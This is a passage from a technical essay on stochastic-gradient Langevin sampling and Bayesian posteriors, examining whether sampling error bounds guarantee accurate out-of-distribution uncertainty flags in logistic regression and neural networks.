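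*User-friendly guarantees for the Langevin Monte Carlo with inaccurate gradient* (Dalalyan and Karagulyan, 2017) retracts a claim, made in a preliminary version, that SGLD's error is of the same order as that of full-gradient sampling. The claim treated the variance of the gradient error as a constant, but this variance grows like N² when U is a sum over N examples. The corrected bound has an extra term of order √(Nhd/b). With h = η/N, this term is of order √(ηd/b), which does not depend on N, in agreement with the lower bound.

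### Why too much spread is not a safe error

SGLD's samples disagree more than they should, but this need not make the out-of-distribution flag more cautious. Developers choose the threshold t on held-out familiar inputs, which they score with the same samples. If minibatch noise doubled every score, the threshold would double too, and the flag would fire on the same inputs as before.

In practice, minibatch noise inflates some scores by a larger factor than others. In a linear model with many weights, the posterior variance along a direction in weight space is 1/(Nc), where c is the average curvature per example in that direction. The better the data determine the weights in that direction, the smaller this variance is. The covariance formula of Brosse and colleagues implies that minibatches add about ηv/(2bc), where v is the gradient variance in the same direction. When the model describes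 the data correctly, v equals c, so minibatches add about η/(2b) in every direction, which makes well-determined and poorly determined directions harder to tell apart.

Suppose that the score is the variance of the prediction, that a familiar input depends on a direction with c = 1, and that an unfamiliar input depends on one with c = 0.25. With N, b and η as before and all scores in units of 0.00001, the exact posterior gives them scores of 2 and 8. A threshold of 4, twice the familiar score, flags the unfamiliar input. SGLD gives scores of about 12.6 and 18.2, so a threshold at twice the familiar score rises to about 25 and misses the unfamiliar input. Keeping the threshold at 4 would not help, because it would also flag the familiar input.

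### Smaller steps, larger batches

The ratio of minibatch noise to injected noise is ηvN/(2b), which is 5 in the example. Using minibatches of 25,000 examples or reducing η to 0.002 lowers it to 0.1. Either change multiplies the computation by 50, because larger minibatches require 50 times as much computation per step and a smaller η requires 50 times as many steps. More generally, if the batch size grows like Nᵃ and the step size h shrinks like N^(−c), the ratio stays constant when a + c = 2. Brosse and colleagues derive the same rule from W2 bounds and note that the total computation is then proportional to N, whether one changes the batch size or the step size.

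Premise 1 can be rescued in this way, and a theorem now covers it. Paulin and Whalley prove in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* that for a strongly log-concave, smooth target and a small enough step,

√α · bias ≤ 12hL√d + min( hσ₄²/2, √(2h)·σ₂ ).

Here σ₂² is the mean squared size of the gradient error and σ₄⁴ is its mean fourth power, both averaged over the posterior. In the example with η = 0.1, the theorem applies, but its bound is about 5.7 posterior standard deviations, which is too large to ensure accuracy. The true bias is 1.5. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 requires a step size about 200 times smaller. If the minibatch errors are roughly Gaussian and the chain starts at the posterior mean, the formula gives about 12,000 steps, or 120 passes through the data. Pedrotti and Whalley's formula for ULA gives about 365 passes for the same accuracy, so minibatches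 save computation here if the steps are small enough.

The fourth power matters because rare, huge gradient errors can cause a larger W2 error than frequent, small ones with the same variance. Adding Gaussian noise of small variance x to a standard Gaussian moves every sample slightly and changes the distribution by a W2 distance of about x/2. If the same variance comes from very rare jumps, most samples don't move but a few land far away, and the distance is close to √x, which is much larger. Paulin and Whalley use such jumps to show that no bound proportional to h can hold for all gradient errors of a given variance.

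How much computation minibatches save depends on the accuracy required. In *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) compare how much computation SGLD and ULA need to estimate a posterior average to within ε when each example's own loss is strongly convex. ULA, which uses full gradients, can need less only if N is below 1/ε and SGLD's minibatches are a small enough fraction of the data. In the running example, with ε at a tenth of a posterior standard deviation, 1/ε is about 2,200 and N is far larger. Ignoring constants, the paper's formulas imply that SGLD needs about 4% as much computation as ULA. The paper also corrects *The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017), which concluded that batch size does not affect the total computation.

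An approach that takes less computation is to keep the step size and inject less noise, so that the injected and minibatch noise together have the right variance. Vollmer and colleagues propose this and show that it removes the minibatch bias to first order in h. It can't work when the minibatch noise alone exceeds the total the diffusion requires, as it does fivefold in the example. In that case their formula gives a variance 7.6 times the posterior's, worse than the 6.3 times from uncorrected SGLD. In their own calculations with 1,000 data points and minibatches of 10, the correction also made results worse at large step sizes and helped only at small ones.

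### Steps that shrink to zero

Welling and Teh's original remedy was to decrease the step size during the run. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, proved that if the steps shrink to zero and their sum is infinite, averages over the chain converge to posterior averages, provided that each sample is weighted by its step size. Welling and Teh had also required the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum, but the 2014 proof does not need this condition.

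Even with the best schedule, in which the k-th step is proportional to k^(−1/3), the typical error falls only like k^(−1/3), compared with k^(−1/2) for ordinary Monte Carlo. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100 times. Teh and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the shrinking steps rather than to the minibatches. Vollmer and colleagues obtain the same rate with the best fixed step for a run of known length.

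This result assumes less about the target's shape than the other results so far. The gradient must push the chain back towards the centre from far away, without becoming so strong that the chain overshoots, but the target need not be log-concave or have a unique mode. However, the theorem describes infinitely long runs and gives no error bound after a stated number of steps. Teh and colleagues add that targets with many dimensions or several modes typically fall outside their analysis.

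### Control variates

Minibatch noise is large because single-example gradients differ widely even at the mode, where their sum, including the prior's term, is zero. A control variate removes this part of the noise. One first finds the mode θ* by ordinary optimization and then estimates the gradient from differences:

ĝ(θ) = ∇U₀(θ) − ∇U₀(θ*) + (N/b) Σ (∇Uᵢ(θ) − ∇Uᵢ(θ*)), summed over the minibatch,

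where U₀ is the prior's term and Uᵢ the loss on example i. The estimate is still right on average, because the full gradient at θ* is zero. Its error vanishes at the mode and grows with the distance from it. In the Gaussian example, every difference equals θ − θ*, so the minibatch noise disappears completely and the chain behaves like ULA.

In other models some noise remains, but the posterior concentrates within a distance of order N^(−1/2) of the mode, where the differences are small. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) puts the variance of the gradient estimate near the mode at order N/b, compared with N²/b for plain SGLD. Brosse and colleagues prove that the bias of the control-variate chain then shrinks like N^(−1/2), as ULA's does. They measured both growth rates of the gradient variance on up to 100,000 examples from covertype, a standard benchmark dataset of forest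 types. At the larger sizes, SGLD and SGD predicted held-out examples about equally well, and the control-variate chain did better.

The sharpest finite-step bound is in Dalalyan and Karagulyan's 2026 paper on average smoothness. For a chain that starts at the mode and uses one example per step, they show that

( (5 + 2.5κₐᵥ + 5κᵣₘₛ²) / ε² ) · log(2/ε²)

single-example gradients are enough for a typical error per weight of ε posterior widths. Here κᵣₘₛ is the root-mean-square of the largest curvatures of the individual losses, divided by the smallest average curvature per example. With both condition numbers at 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 281,000 gradients, whatever the size of the dataset. For 50,000 examples that is fewer than six passes, while their bound for ULA requires about 2,100. Finding the mode and computing the gradients there cost extra. The dependence on conditioning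 is worse than ULA's, because κᵣₘₛ enters squared, but earlier bounds had its cube and also required every single loss to be convex.

All of this depends on a unique mode. The theorem requires U to be strongly convex and the step size not to exceed a limit set by the same curvatures. *Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2017) finds a benefit only if the reference point gets close enough to the posterior mean as N grows. If U has several separate minima, a chain that moves between them gets far from its reference point, and the differences that should be small become large. Other variants update the reference point during the run and do not require a known mode, but when Brosse and colleagues wrote, detailed W2 bounds for these variants existed only for strongly log-concave targets.

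### Rejection sampling with noisy gradients

Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *High-accuracy log-concave sampling with stochastic queries*, built a sampler whose accept-or-reject test needs only minibatch gradients. At each step, the sampler adds Gaussian noise to the current weights θ to get a point y, then draws new weights from the target density multiplied by a narrow Gaussian centred on y. Because that Gaussian is narrow, another Gaussian approximates the product well. The sampler proposes weights from that approximation and rejects some of them to correct its error.

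To be exact, it must accept a proposal x with probability proportional to exp(w(x)), where w(x) is the logarithm of the ratio between the wanted density and the proposal density. Nobody can compute w(x) cheaply, but a minibatch gradient at a random point on a path to x gives a noisy estimate that is right on average. Suppose that all estimates lie between −1 and 1. The sampler draws a random whole number J from a Poisson distribution with mean 2, collects J independent estimates W₁, …, W_J, and accepts with probability

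(1 + W₁)/2 × … × (1 + W_J)/2.

For a given J, the mean of this product is ((1 + w(x))/2)ᴶ. Averaging over J as well gives exp(w(x) − 1), which is proportional to exp(w(x)). The gradient noise wastes some proposals but does not bias the result.

Bias arises only when an estimate falls outside the allowed range and the sampler clips it. How often this happens depends on the tails of the gradient errors. If the chance of a large error falls exponentially with its size, on a scale σ, then for a strongly log-concave, smooth target, about κ√d + σ²/α gradient estimates, multiplied by a power of log(1/ε), are enough to reach a total variation error of ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 then multiplies this number by only a modest factor. If the errors are known only to have bounded variance, the number must grow like 1/ε, so the same reduction multiplies it by about 100. Chen, Chewi and colleagues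 prove that no algorithm can do better in this case. Their proof uses two Gaussian targets with slightly different means, a difference that rare, very large gradient errors can hide.

Their guarantee also covers smooth targets that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, so the target need not be log-concave or have a unique mode. This weaker condition still holds under bounded changes to U, but the computation required grows with the constant in the inequality. A version for finite datasets recomputes the full gradient from time to time and uses the latest point where it did so as its reference, so it does not need to find the mode either. These results apply to the rejection-based sampler but not to SGLD, which has no rejection step and so keeps whatever error the minibatch introduces.

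## From accurate weight samples to an accurate flag

Premise 2 holds that if the sampled weights are distributed almost like the posterior, then the uncertainty score is almost right at every input. Bayesian logistic regression is a good model on which to test this, because the sampling theorems apply to it in full. The model gives class A the probability σ(x·θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the number x·θ is the logit. With a Gaussian prior of precision λ, meaning a variance of 1/λ per weight, the curvature limits are

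α = λ and L = λ + λₘₐₓ(XᵀX)/4,

where the rows of X are the training inputs and λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue. As *Accelerating Langevin Monte Carlo Sampling* (2025) notes, the strong convexity comes from the prior's quadratic term. The earlier example with 1,000 weights and inputs of length 1 had λ = 1 and L ≤ 2,501, and about 74 million ULA steps guaranteed a W2 error of at most 0.1.

Durmus and Moulines tried ULA on this model with five real datasets of 9 to 167 features, including credit records and heart disease cases. They compared its samples with 20 million iterations of a slower sampler designed for logistic regression, and concluded that ULA is a workable alternative. But they compared only one weight at a time, which checks the logits only of inputs with a single nonzero feature. An uncertainty score depends on combinations of weights, so the theorems are needed to show that it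 is accurate.

### What a Wasserstein bound guarantees

If we pair each sampled θ with a posterior draw θ′ in the way that attains W2, their logits at input x differ by at most ‖x‖·‖θ − θ′‖, so the root-mean-square difference is at most ‖x‖·W2. The logit's mean and standard deviation can therefore each be wrong by at most ‖x‖·W2. Dalalyan and Karagulyan (2017) prefer W2 because, unlike total variation, it directly controls the first two moments.

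The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so the averaged probability is wrong by at most ‖x‖·W2/4. With W2 = 0.1, that is 0.025 for an input of length 1 and 0.25 for an input of length 10. At length 40 the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound is therefore weakest for inputs far from the origin, which are often the ones a flag is meant to catch.

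Log-concavity gives a second bound that does not grow with distance. Let s be the posterior standard deviation of the logit per unit of input length in the direction of x. A log-concave density with standard deviation s never exceeds 1/s, so only a limited share of the posterior puts the logit close enough to zero for a small error to flip its sign. The error in the averaged probability is therefore at most 1.9·(W2/s)^(2/3) at any distance. This bound is weak, at 0.41 when W2 is a tenth of s and 0.09 when W2 is a hundredth of s.

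The ratio W2/s also varies with direction. If the training inputs never vary along some direction, the posterior there is as wide as the prior, so s = 1 and a W2 of 0.1 permits an error of 10% of the posterior's width. Where the data add a curvature of 2,500, s is about 0.02, and the same W2 permits an error of five times the posterior's width. The guarantee is loosest, relative to the true uncertainty, in the directions that the data determine best. Familiar inputs lie mostly along these directions, so the looseness matters for false alarms.

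### What a total variation bound guarantees

A predicted probability f lies between 0 and 1, so its average over the weights equals the integral of P(f > a) over a from 0 to 1. If two weight distributions are at total variation distance δ, P(f > a) differs between them by at most δ for every a. The average therefore also differs by at most δ, whatever the input's length or direction.

This guarantee takes more computation. For potentials with bounded third derivatives, which include logistic regression, the number of steps in Durmus and Moulines's 2016 bound grows like d·log²(d)/δ, up to logarithms of δ. They derive total variation bounds from Wasserstein bounds using the diffusion's noise, which blurs small displacements. If two copies of the exact diffusion start from distributions a Wasserstein distance w apart, the total variation distance between their distributions after time t is at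 most w/√(4πt). With w = 0.1 and t = 1, this is 0.028. (Their 2015 paper defines total variation distance as twice the one used here, so its bounds can be halved.)

### Entropy and mutual information

The scores are computed from these averages. With two classes, let h(p) be the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Since h is concave and zero at both ends, an error of δ ≤ 1/2 in the averaged probability changes the predictive entropy by at most h(δ). Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the single models. Each of those entropies lies between 0 and 1 bit, so their average changes by at most δ, and the mutual information changes by at most h(δ) + δ.

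| Total variation distance δ | Largest error in the averaged probability | Largest error in predictive entropy (bits) | Largest error in mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

The errors in the scores are much larger than δ because h is infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so a small error in a confident prediction changes its entropy by much more than the error itself. If the averaged probability is known to be between 0.1 and 0.9, the slope of h is at most 3.2 and an error of 0.01 changes the entropy by at most 0.032. With C classes, the bound on the entropy error is h(δ) + δ·log₂(C − 1), and the second term of the mutual information adds δ·log₂C. For ten classes and δ = 0.01, the total is about 0.15 bits.

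A Wasserstein bound also limits the error in the scores. The averaged probability changes by at most ‖x‖·W2/4, and the average entropy of the single models by at most 0.33·‖x‖·W2. For an input of length 1 and W2 = 0.1, the error in mutual information is guaranteed only to be at most 0.20 bits. That equals the threshold of 0.2 in the earlier example with three networks, so the 74 million steps are not enough. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.02 bits requires a W2 of about 0.0067. Pedrotti and Whalley's formula for ULA then gives about 1.5 billion steps.

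### Inputs near the threshold

If the computed score is always within δ of the exact one, the two can lead to different decisions only when the exact score lies between t − δ and t + δ. With t = 0.2 and δ = 0.09 bits, this band runs from 0.11 to 0.29 bits. No theorem about weights limits how many inputs fall inside the band, because that depends on which inputs the system receives.

A user can still check each case. If the computed score is more than δ from t, the exact score is on the same side of t. Otherwise, the guarantee does not determine the flag, and a cautious system would pass the input to a person. This reduces misses due to sampling error but adds false alarms.

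### Averaging 10 to 100 samples

The bounds so far compare averages over whole distributions. In practice the score is averaged over T samples, often between 10 and 100, which adds random error. If the samples are independent, the standard deviation of the averaged probability is at most 1/(2√T), which is 0.16 for ten samples and 0.05 for a hundred. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, the error is below 0.43 for ten samples and below 0.14 for a hundred with at least 95% probability. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 this way takes about 18,400 samples. This Monte Carlo error can easily exceed the sampler's bias, and running a longer chain before drawing the same number of samples doesn't reduce it.

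Mutual information also comes out too low on average, because averaging few networks understates their disagreement. When the disagreement is mild, the shortfall is a fraction of about 1/T, or 10% for ten samples, and choosing the threshold with the same T corrects for most of it. Rare disagreement is a more serious problem. Suppose that, for some input, networks with 98% of the posterior probability confidently predict class A and the other 2% confidently predict class B. The exact mutual information is 0.14 bits, but there is an 82% chance that ten samples all predict A, which gives a score of zero. With a hundred samples, the chance is still 13%. Developers usually reuse the same samples for every input, so a set that includes none of the 2% misses every input on which only those networks would have disagreed.

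Premise 2 requires accuracy at every input, which a small number of samples can't provide. With T sampled weight vectors of dimension d, where T < d, the equations x·θₜ = c have fewer constraints than unknowns, so they have a solution x for any c unless the samples happen to be linearly dependent. At each solution, all T models return the same probability σ(c), so the mutual information is exactly zero. With 1,000 weights and 100 samples, these solutions form a 900-dimensional set for each c. An input chosen without knowledge of the samples is unlikely to fall exactly on this set, but someone who knows the samples can find one that does by solving the equations.

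Averaging consecutive states of a chain is less accurate than averaging the same number of independent samples, because each state is close to the last. For a quantity whose slope with respect to the weights is bounded, Durmus and Moulines bound the variance of the chain average by a constant divided by the total simulated time, which is the number of steps times the step size. The bound does not depend on the dimension. In the running example, 74 million steps cover only 7.8 units of time. For an input of length 1, averaging over another 74 million states guarantees a standard deviation of at most 0.13. The corresponding bound for independent samples reaches 0.13 with only about four samples. The chain really is this slow along directions that the data leave undetermined, because only the prior pulls it back. Running a hundred separate chains gives a hundred independent samples, but takes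 a hundred times the computation.

### The constant for a deep network

In logistic regression, the sensitivity of the logit to the weights is the input x, whatever the weights are. Once a network has a hidden layer, the sensitivity also depends on the weights. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) writes out a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Within a region where the same units are active, and leaving out bias terms, the output is the input multiplied by each layer's weight matrix in turn, with the inactive units removed. The sensitivity to one layer's weights is therefore a product of all the other layers' matrices.

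In a network with output w₂·max(0, w₁x), the effect of a small weight change depends on how large the weights already are. Take x = 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, raising both weights by 0.1 raises the output by 0.21. At w₁ = w₂ = 10, the same change raises it by 2.01. So no single constant can replace ‖x‖ in the Wasserstein bound, and the size of the weights has to be controlled too.

With three layers, W2 may not even control the mean output. For example, if the output is the product of three weights, we can move a trillionth of the probability to a point where each weight is 10,000. This changes the distribution by less than 0.02 in W2 distance but adds about 1 to the mean output. The averaged class probability changes by at most a trillionth, because each sample's class probability is between 0 and 1.

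Linearising the network recovers a constant near a typical setting of the weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the mean weights, so the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of x. This expansion describes only small deviations from the mean. The total variation argument needs no such approximation, because it uses only the fact that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. It holds for any architecture, provided one can prove a total variation bound for that network's posterior.

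### Certain predictions far from the data

Suppose that the sampler is exact and the number of samples unlimited. Start at any input x₀ and move a distance r in a direction u, so that the logit is x₀·θ + r(u·θ). As r grows, the second term dominates. A model with u·θ > 0 gives class A a probability that tends to 1, and a model with u·θ < 0 gives it one that tends to 0. The averaged probability therefore tends to

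P(u·θ > 0 | D),

the posterior probability that moving in direction u favours class A. If the posterior is Gaussian, and u·θ has mean m and standard deviation s, the limit is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. In the limit each single model is certain, so its own entropy is zero and mutual information equals predictive entropy.

| m/s | Limiting probability of class A | Limiting value of both scores (bits) |
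|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.9999997 | 0.000007 |

A threshold of 0.2 bits on mutual information flags infinitely distant inputs only if m/s is between −1.86 and 1.86. When m/s is 5, about one model in 3.5 million gives a different prediction from the rest, so a hundred samples would almost certainly all agree. Premise 4 fails here because the sampler meets every condition of the theorems, yet the input is not flagged however far it is from the data.

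Confidence can even rise with distance. With m = 1, s = 0.5 and x₀ = 0, the averaged probability of class A is 72% at distance 1, 95% at distance 5 and 97% at distance 10, so predictive entropy falls. Mutual information rises, but only to about 0.12 bits at distance 5 and 0.16 bits as distance goes to infinity, which is still below the threshold.

The ratio m/s measures how strongly the data support one class over another along a given direction. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of training examples, so a hundred times as much data raises a ratio of 2 to about 20. More data therefore make the model more certain about distant inputs along the directions that separate the classes, even though the training data include no inputs that far away.

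The flag does work for features that never varied in training. Along such a direction, the posterior is the same as the prior, so m = 0 and the scores rise towards 1 bit. Most unfamiliar inputs combine both kinds of change. Suppose one direction has m = 1 and s = 0.1, the training data do not vary along a second, and λ = 1. An input that moves q units along the second direction per unit along the first has a ratio of 1/√(0.01 + q²). At q = 0.1 the ratio is 7.1 and the input is not flagged. The limiting score exceeds 0.2 bits only when q is above about 0.53. Distance alone therefore does not ensure detection, which also depends on the direction of the change.

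Strong log-concavity makes the effect of the chain's starting point fade, and it also limits how much predictions can differ across the posterior. This holds even though a logistic regression posterior is not exactly Gaussian. The tails of u·θ are at least as light as those of a Gaussian with variance 1/α, so when m is positive, the probability that u·θ is negative is at most exp(−αm²/2). With α = 1 and m = 5, the limiting confidence is at least 0.999996.

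Kristiadi and colleagues present the far-away limit as a success for Bayesian averaging compared with a single trained ReLU network, whose confidence tends to 1 along almost every direction. They prove that averaging over a Gaussian distribution on the last layer's weights keeps the limit below 1. In the probit approximation they use, the limit is at most σ(1.6·‖μ‖/s₀), where μ is the mean weight vector and s₀ the smallest standard deviation in any direction. But if ‖μ‖ is ten times s₀, the bound is 0.9999999. In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), they acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that Bayesian networks can remain overconfident. The logit's mean and standard deviation both grow linearly with distance, so their ratio settles at a constant. Their remedy adds a random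 function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, which drives the ratio to zero and the prediction towards uniform. The extra uncertainty comes from the model's design, since there are no data at those distances to determine it.

A weaker prior is a simpler way to widen the posterior. Kristiadi and colleagues show that, for a fixed mean, raising the prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, but they warn that this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. A weaker prior also slows sampling in logistic regression. Because α = λ, dividing λ by ten makes the condition number nearly ten times as large when most of L comes from the data, and the number of steps the theorems require grows in proportion.

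## Why neural network posteriors are not log-concave or smooth

Logistic regression meets the conditions of the sampling theorems because its logit is linear in the weights. Premise 3 is that the posterior of a network with a hidden layer is strongly log-concave and smooth, or near enough. Both parts are false because weights in such a network multiply other weights, and a network with two weights is enough to show this.

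### Interchangeable hidden units

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The swap doesn't change the prior density either, because the usual Gaussian prior gives every weight in a layer the same variance. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) notes that two weight settings with the same function and the same prior density have the same posterior density. Since K units can be ordered in K! ways, each mode of the posterior has up to K! copies (fewer if some of its units are identical). With an odd activation function such as tanh, reversing the signs of all of a unit's weights also preserves the function, which multiplies the number of copies by up to 2ᴷ, for a total of up to 3.7 billion with ten units.

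If a density is log-concave and two points have equal density, their midpoint must have at least that density. A network with one input and two ReLU units can compute |x| with incoming weights 1 and −1 and both outgoing weights equal to 1. Swapping the units exchanges the incoming weights but leaves the function unchanged. At the midpoint between these two settings, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

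Suppose the training set has N examples at x = 1 and x = −1, all labelled 1, the noise variance is 1, and the prior precision is λ. Both copies fit the data perfectly. Moving to the midpoint raises the loss by N/2 and, because the weights are smaller, lowers the prior term by λ. When N exceeds 2λ, the midpoint has a lower density than the copies, so the posterior is not log-concave.

The same argument covers wider layers. Averaging a network's parameters over all K! orderings of its hidden units gives K identical units, which together can compute only what a single unit can. Under a log-concave posterior, this one-unit network would have to be at least as probable as the best full-width network. Approximate methods run into the same problem. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) reports that a single-peaked approximation to such a posterior can peak between equivalent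 modes, where predictions are worse.

### The smallest case, y = ab

The simplest network with a hidden layer has one linear hidden unit, an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, so its output is abx. With N observations at x = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the potential is

U(a, b) = λ(a² + b²)/2 + ½ Σ(yᵢ − ab)².

Let c be the sum of the labels (in general, the sum of xᵢyᵢ). The Hessian at the origin has λ on the diagonal and −c off it, so its eigenvalues are λ + c and λ − c. The second is the curvature in the direction in which both weights increase equally. It is negative when c exceeds λ, and more data make it more negative because a positive c grows with the number of examples. With 100 labels that average 1 and λ = 10, the eigenvalues are 110 and −90. The origin is then a saddle between two modes, at a = b = 0.95 and a = b = −0.95.

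Keeping only positive values of a would remove one of the two modes, but the remaining posterior would still not be log-concave. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both give ab = 1 and have the same density. At their midpoint, ab is 1.56 and the density is about 27,000 times lower. The density drops because good settings lie along the curve where ab is close to 1, and a straight line between two points on that curve leaves it.

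Extra hidden units connect the modes. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) study this model with K linear units, whose output is x times the inner product of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors. Rotating both vectors together changes neither the output nor the prior, so the modes join into a ring with two units and a sphere with more. In the example with 100 labels, though, the density is still about 4 × 10¹⁷ times lower at the centre of the ring than on the ring.

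Kobialka and colleagues also sampled ReLU networks and found that in wider networks, the distributions of single weights have fewer gaps and look more like the prior. This is not evidence that the joint posterior is log-concave. The distribution of one weight integrates over all the others, so it can peak at zero even when the network with every weight at zero is extremely improbable.

### Copies and functionally distinct modes

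One objection is that symmetric copies make identical predictions, so a sampler that finds only one of them loses nothing. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that if the posterior consists of equally probable reorderings of one network's units, the weights vary but the variance of the prediction is exactly zero. In the paper's experiments with data from a five-unit ReLU network, chains switched orderings less than once per run on average, but predictions from networks of the right width still converged to the true function as the amount of data grew.

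Other work suggests that many modes that look separate are copies of one another with the units reordered. *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) reports that once the units of two approximate posteriors are put in matching order, solutions interpolated between them are still good approximations. In *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rochussen (2024) removes the copies by fixing selected weights and finds that existing approximate inference methods then perform better.

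The objection is right about copies, so K! is a poor measure of how hard it is to compute an uncertainty score. But it does not restore log-concavity, since the y = ab posterior is not log-concave even when restricted to positive a. The objection also does not apply to modes that agree on the training data but compute different functions, and the out-of-distribution flag depends on these modes.

The two-weight network can be extended to have such modes. Give its hidden unit a second input z, connected by a weight that pretraining has fixed at 1. The output becomes

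b(ax + z) = abx + bz.

If z is zero throughout training, the posterior over a and b is the same as before. The two modes are equally probable and make the same prediction on every training input. On an input with x = 1 and z = 1, however, one mode predicts 1.85 and the other −0.05. (If the weight on z were free, with a symmetric prior, reversing all three signs would preserve the function and the modes would be copies again.)

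Under the exact posterior, the predictive standard deviation is about 0.97 for this unfamiliar input and 0.1 for a familiar one. A chain confined to one mode gives only about 0.2 for the unfamiliar input. With a threshold of 0.5, the input would be flagged under the exact posterior but not from the chain's samples, even if the chain sampled its mode perfectly.

Practitioners therefore often run several chains from different starting points, which *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes as effective against multiple modes. In this example, if each chain is equally likely to end up in either mode, five chains will all end up in the same mode with probability 1/16. In real networks, nobody knows how many distinct functions there are to find.

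Kobialka and colleagues measured how predictions improved as they added chains, for a fully connected network on airfoil noise data and a convolutional one on images of clothing. The improvement levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. This suggests that different chains find different functions, and that a moderate number of chains captures the differences that matter on these benchmarks. Those chains may not capture the differences that matter for unfamiliar inputs, because modes that give similar predictions on the benchmark can give different ones elsewhere.

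### Gradients that grow too fast

Smoothness requires a single constant L that limits the curvature everywhere. In the y = ab model, the curvature in the direction of a is λ + Nb², which grows without limit as b grows. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) proves that the squared loss of a linear network with m layers is a polynomial of degree 2m in the weights. Its gradient has degree 2m − 1, so with two or more layers it grows faster than linearly and no global L exists.

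ULA can then diverge. Take U(x) = x⁴/4, whose gradient is x³. Without noise, one step gives

x − hx³ = x(1 − hx²),

which is further from zero than x whenever x² > 2/h. For h = 0.01 the limit is at 14.1. A chain that starts at 15 goes to −18.75, then to 47, then to about −1,000, and after four steps it is at about 10 million. A quadratic potential has a step size that is safe from every starting point, but here the limit 2/x² falls with distance, so no fixed step size is safe everywhere.

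A chain that starts near zero may stay stable for a very long time, because the target has almost no probability beyond 14. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the chain always has some chance of crossing that limit. Once it is well beyond the limit, noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 per step is too small to bring it back. Hitchcock and Hoogland collect several earlier proofs that ULA fails to converge when gradients grow faster than linearly, and some SGLD runs in their own benchmark also diverged.

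An escape with a probability of one in a trillion hardly changes the total variation distance, but after a few steps it rules out any useful W2 bound. The escaped chain's distance from zero is roughly cubed at every step, so the escape soon dominates the root-mean-square distance.

ReLU units also break smoothness at small weights. Consider the loss ½(1 − max(0, w))² for a single weight w. Its slope is zero for negative w and jumps to −1 as w becomes positive. Points on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by nearly 1, so no finite L exists. The coupling proof for ULA used L to limit how much the gradient changes during a step. The loss is also not convex, because its slope drops as w increases through zero.

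### Minima with flat directions

A minimum is degenerate if the Hessian there has a zero eigenvalue, so that the loss has no curvature in some direction. In the y = ab model, suppose that the labels average zero. Up to a constant, the potential is

U(a, b) = λ(a² + b²)/2 + Na²b²/2.

All second derivatives of the data term vanish at the origin, so the Hessian of U there is λI, however many examples there are. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the curvature at a minimum, so it would return the prior unchanged. The true posterior becomes cross-shaped as data accumulates, because either weight can be large as long as the other is close to zero.

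The region around the cross also shrinks more slowly than it would for a Gaussian. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region where a²b² is at most ε has area 2√ε(2 + log(1/ε)). Reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ makes this area about 7 times smaller, whereas the disc where a² + b² is at most ε becomes 100 times smaller. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the exponent of ε the local learning coefficient. It is ½ for the cross and 1 for the disc. In general, it is half the number of weights at a non-degenerate minimum and can be smaller at a degenerate one.

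In ReLU networks with more units than they need, the posterior stays flat along some directions even with a Gaussian prior. Papers by Rügamer and by Kobialka and colleagues analyse splitting one unit into two copies, with all of its weights multiplied by √s in one copy and by √(1 − s) in the other. The copies contribute fractions s and 1 − s of the original output, so the total output is unchanged. Their squared weights also add up to the original total, so neither the loss nor the prior depends on s.

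Varying s therefore traces an arc of equally good minima, whereas a strongly convex potential has only one minimum. Halfway along the straight line between the arc's ends, each copy has half the original weights and contributes a quarter of the original output, so together they produce only half of it. More data do not shorten the arc. Kobialka and colleagues derive the distribution of the shares along it, and the networks that Rügamer sampled matched that distribution closely. Such splits do not change predictions, so they are harmless to the flag, but they mean that the lower curvature bound α in the theorems is not positive.

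Placing a Gaussian at each mode does not solve the problem either. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, prove that the error of such a mixture falls like 1/√n, where n is an inverse-temperature parameter that can stand for the amount of data. Their theorem requires finitely many minima, each with curvature above a fixed positive level in every direction. It does not cover an arc of minima, because there are infinitely many of them and each has zero curvature in the direction of the arc.

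### Tamed and randomized steps
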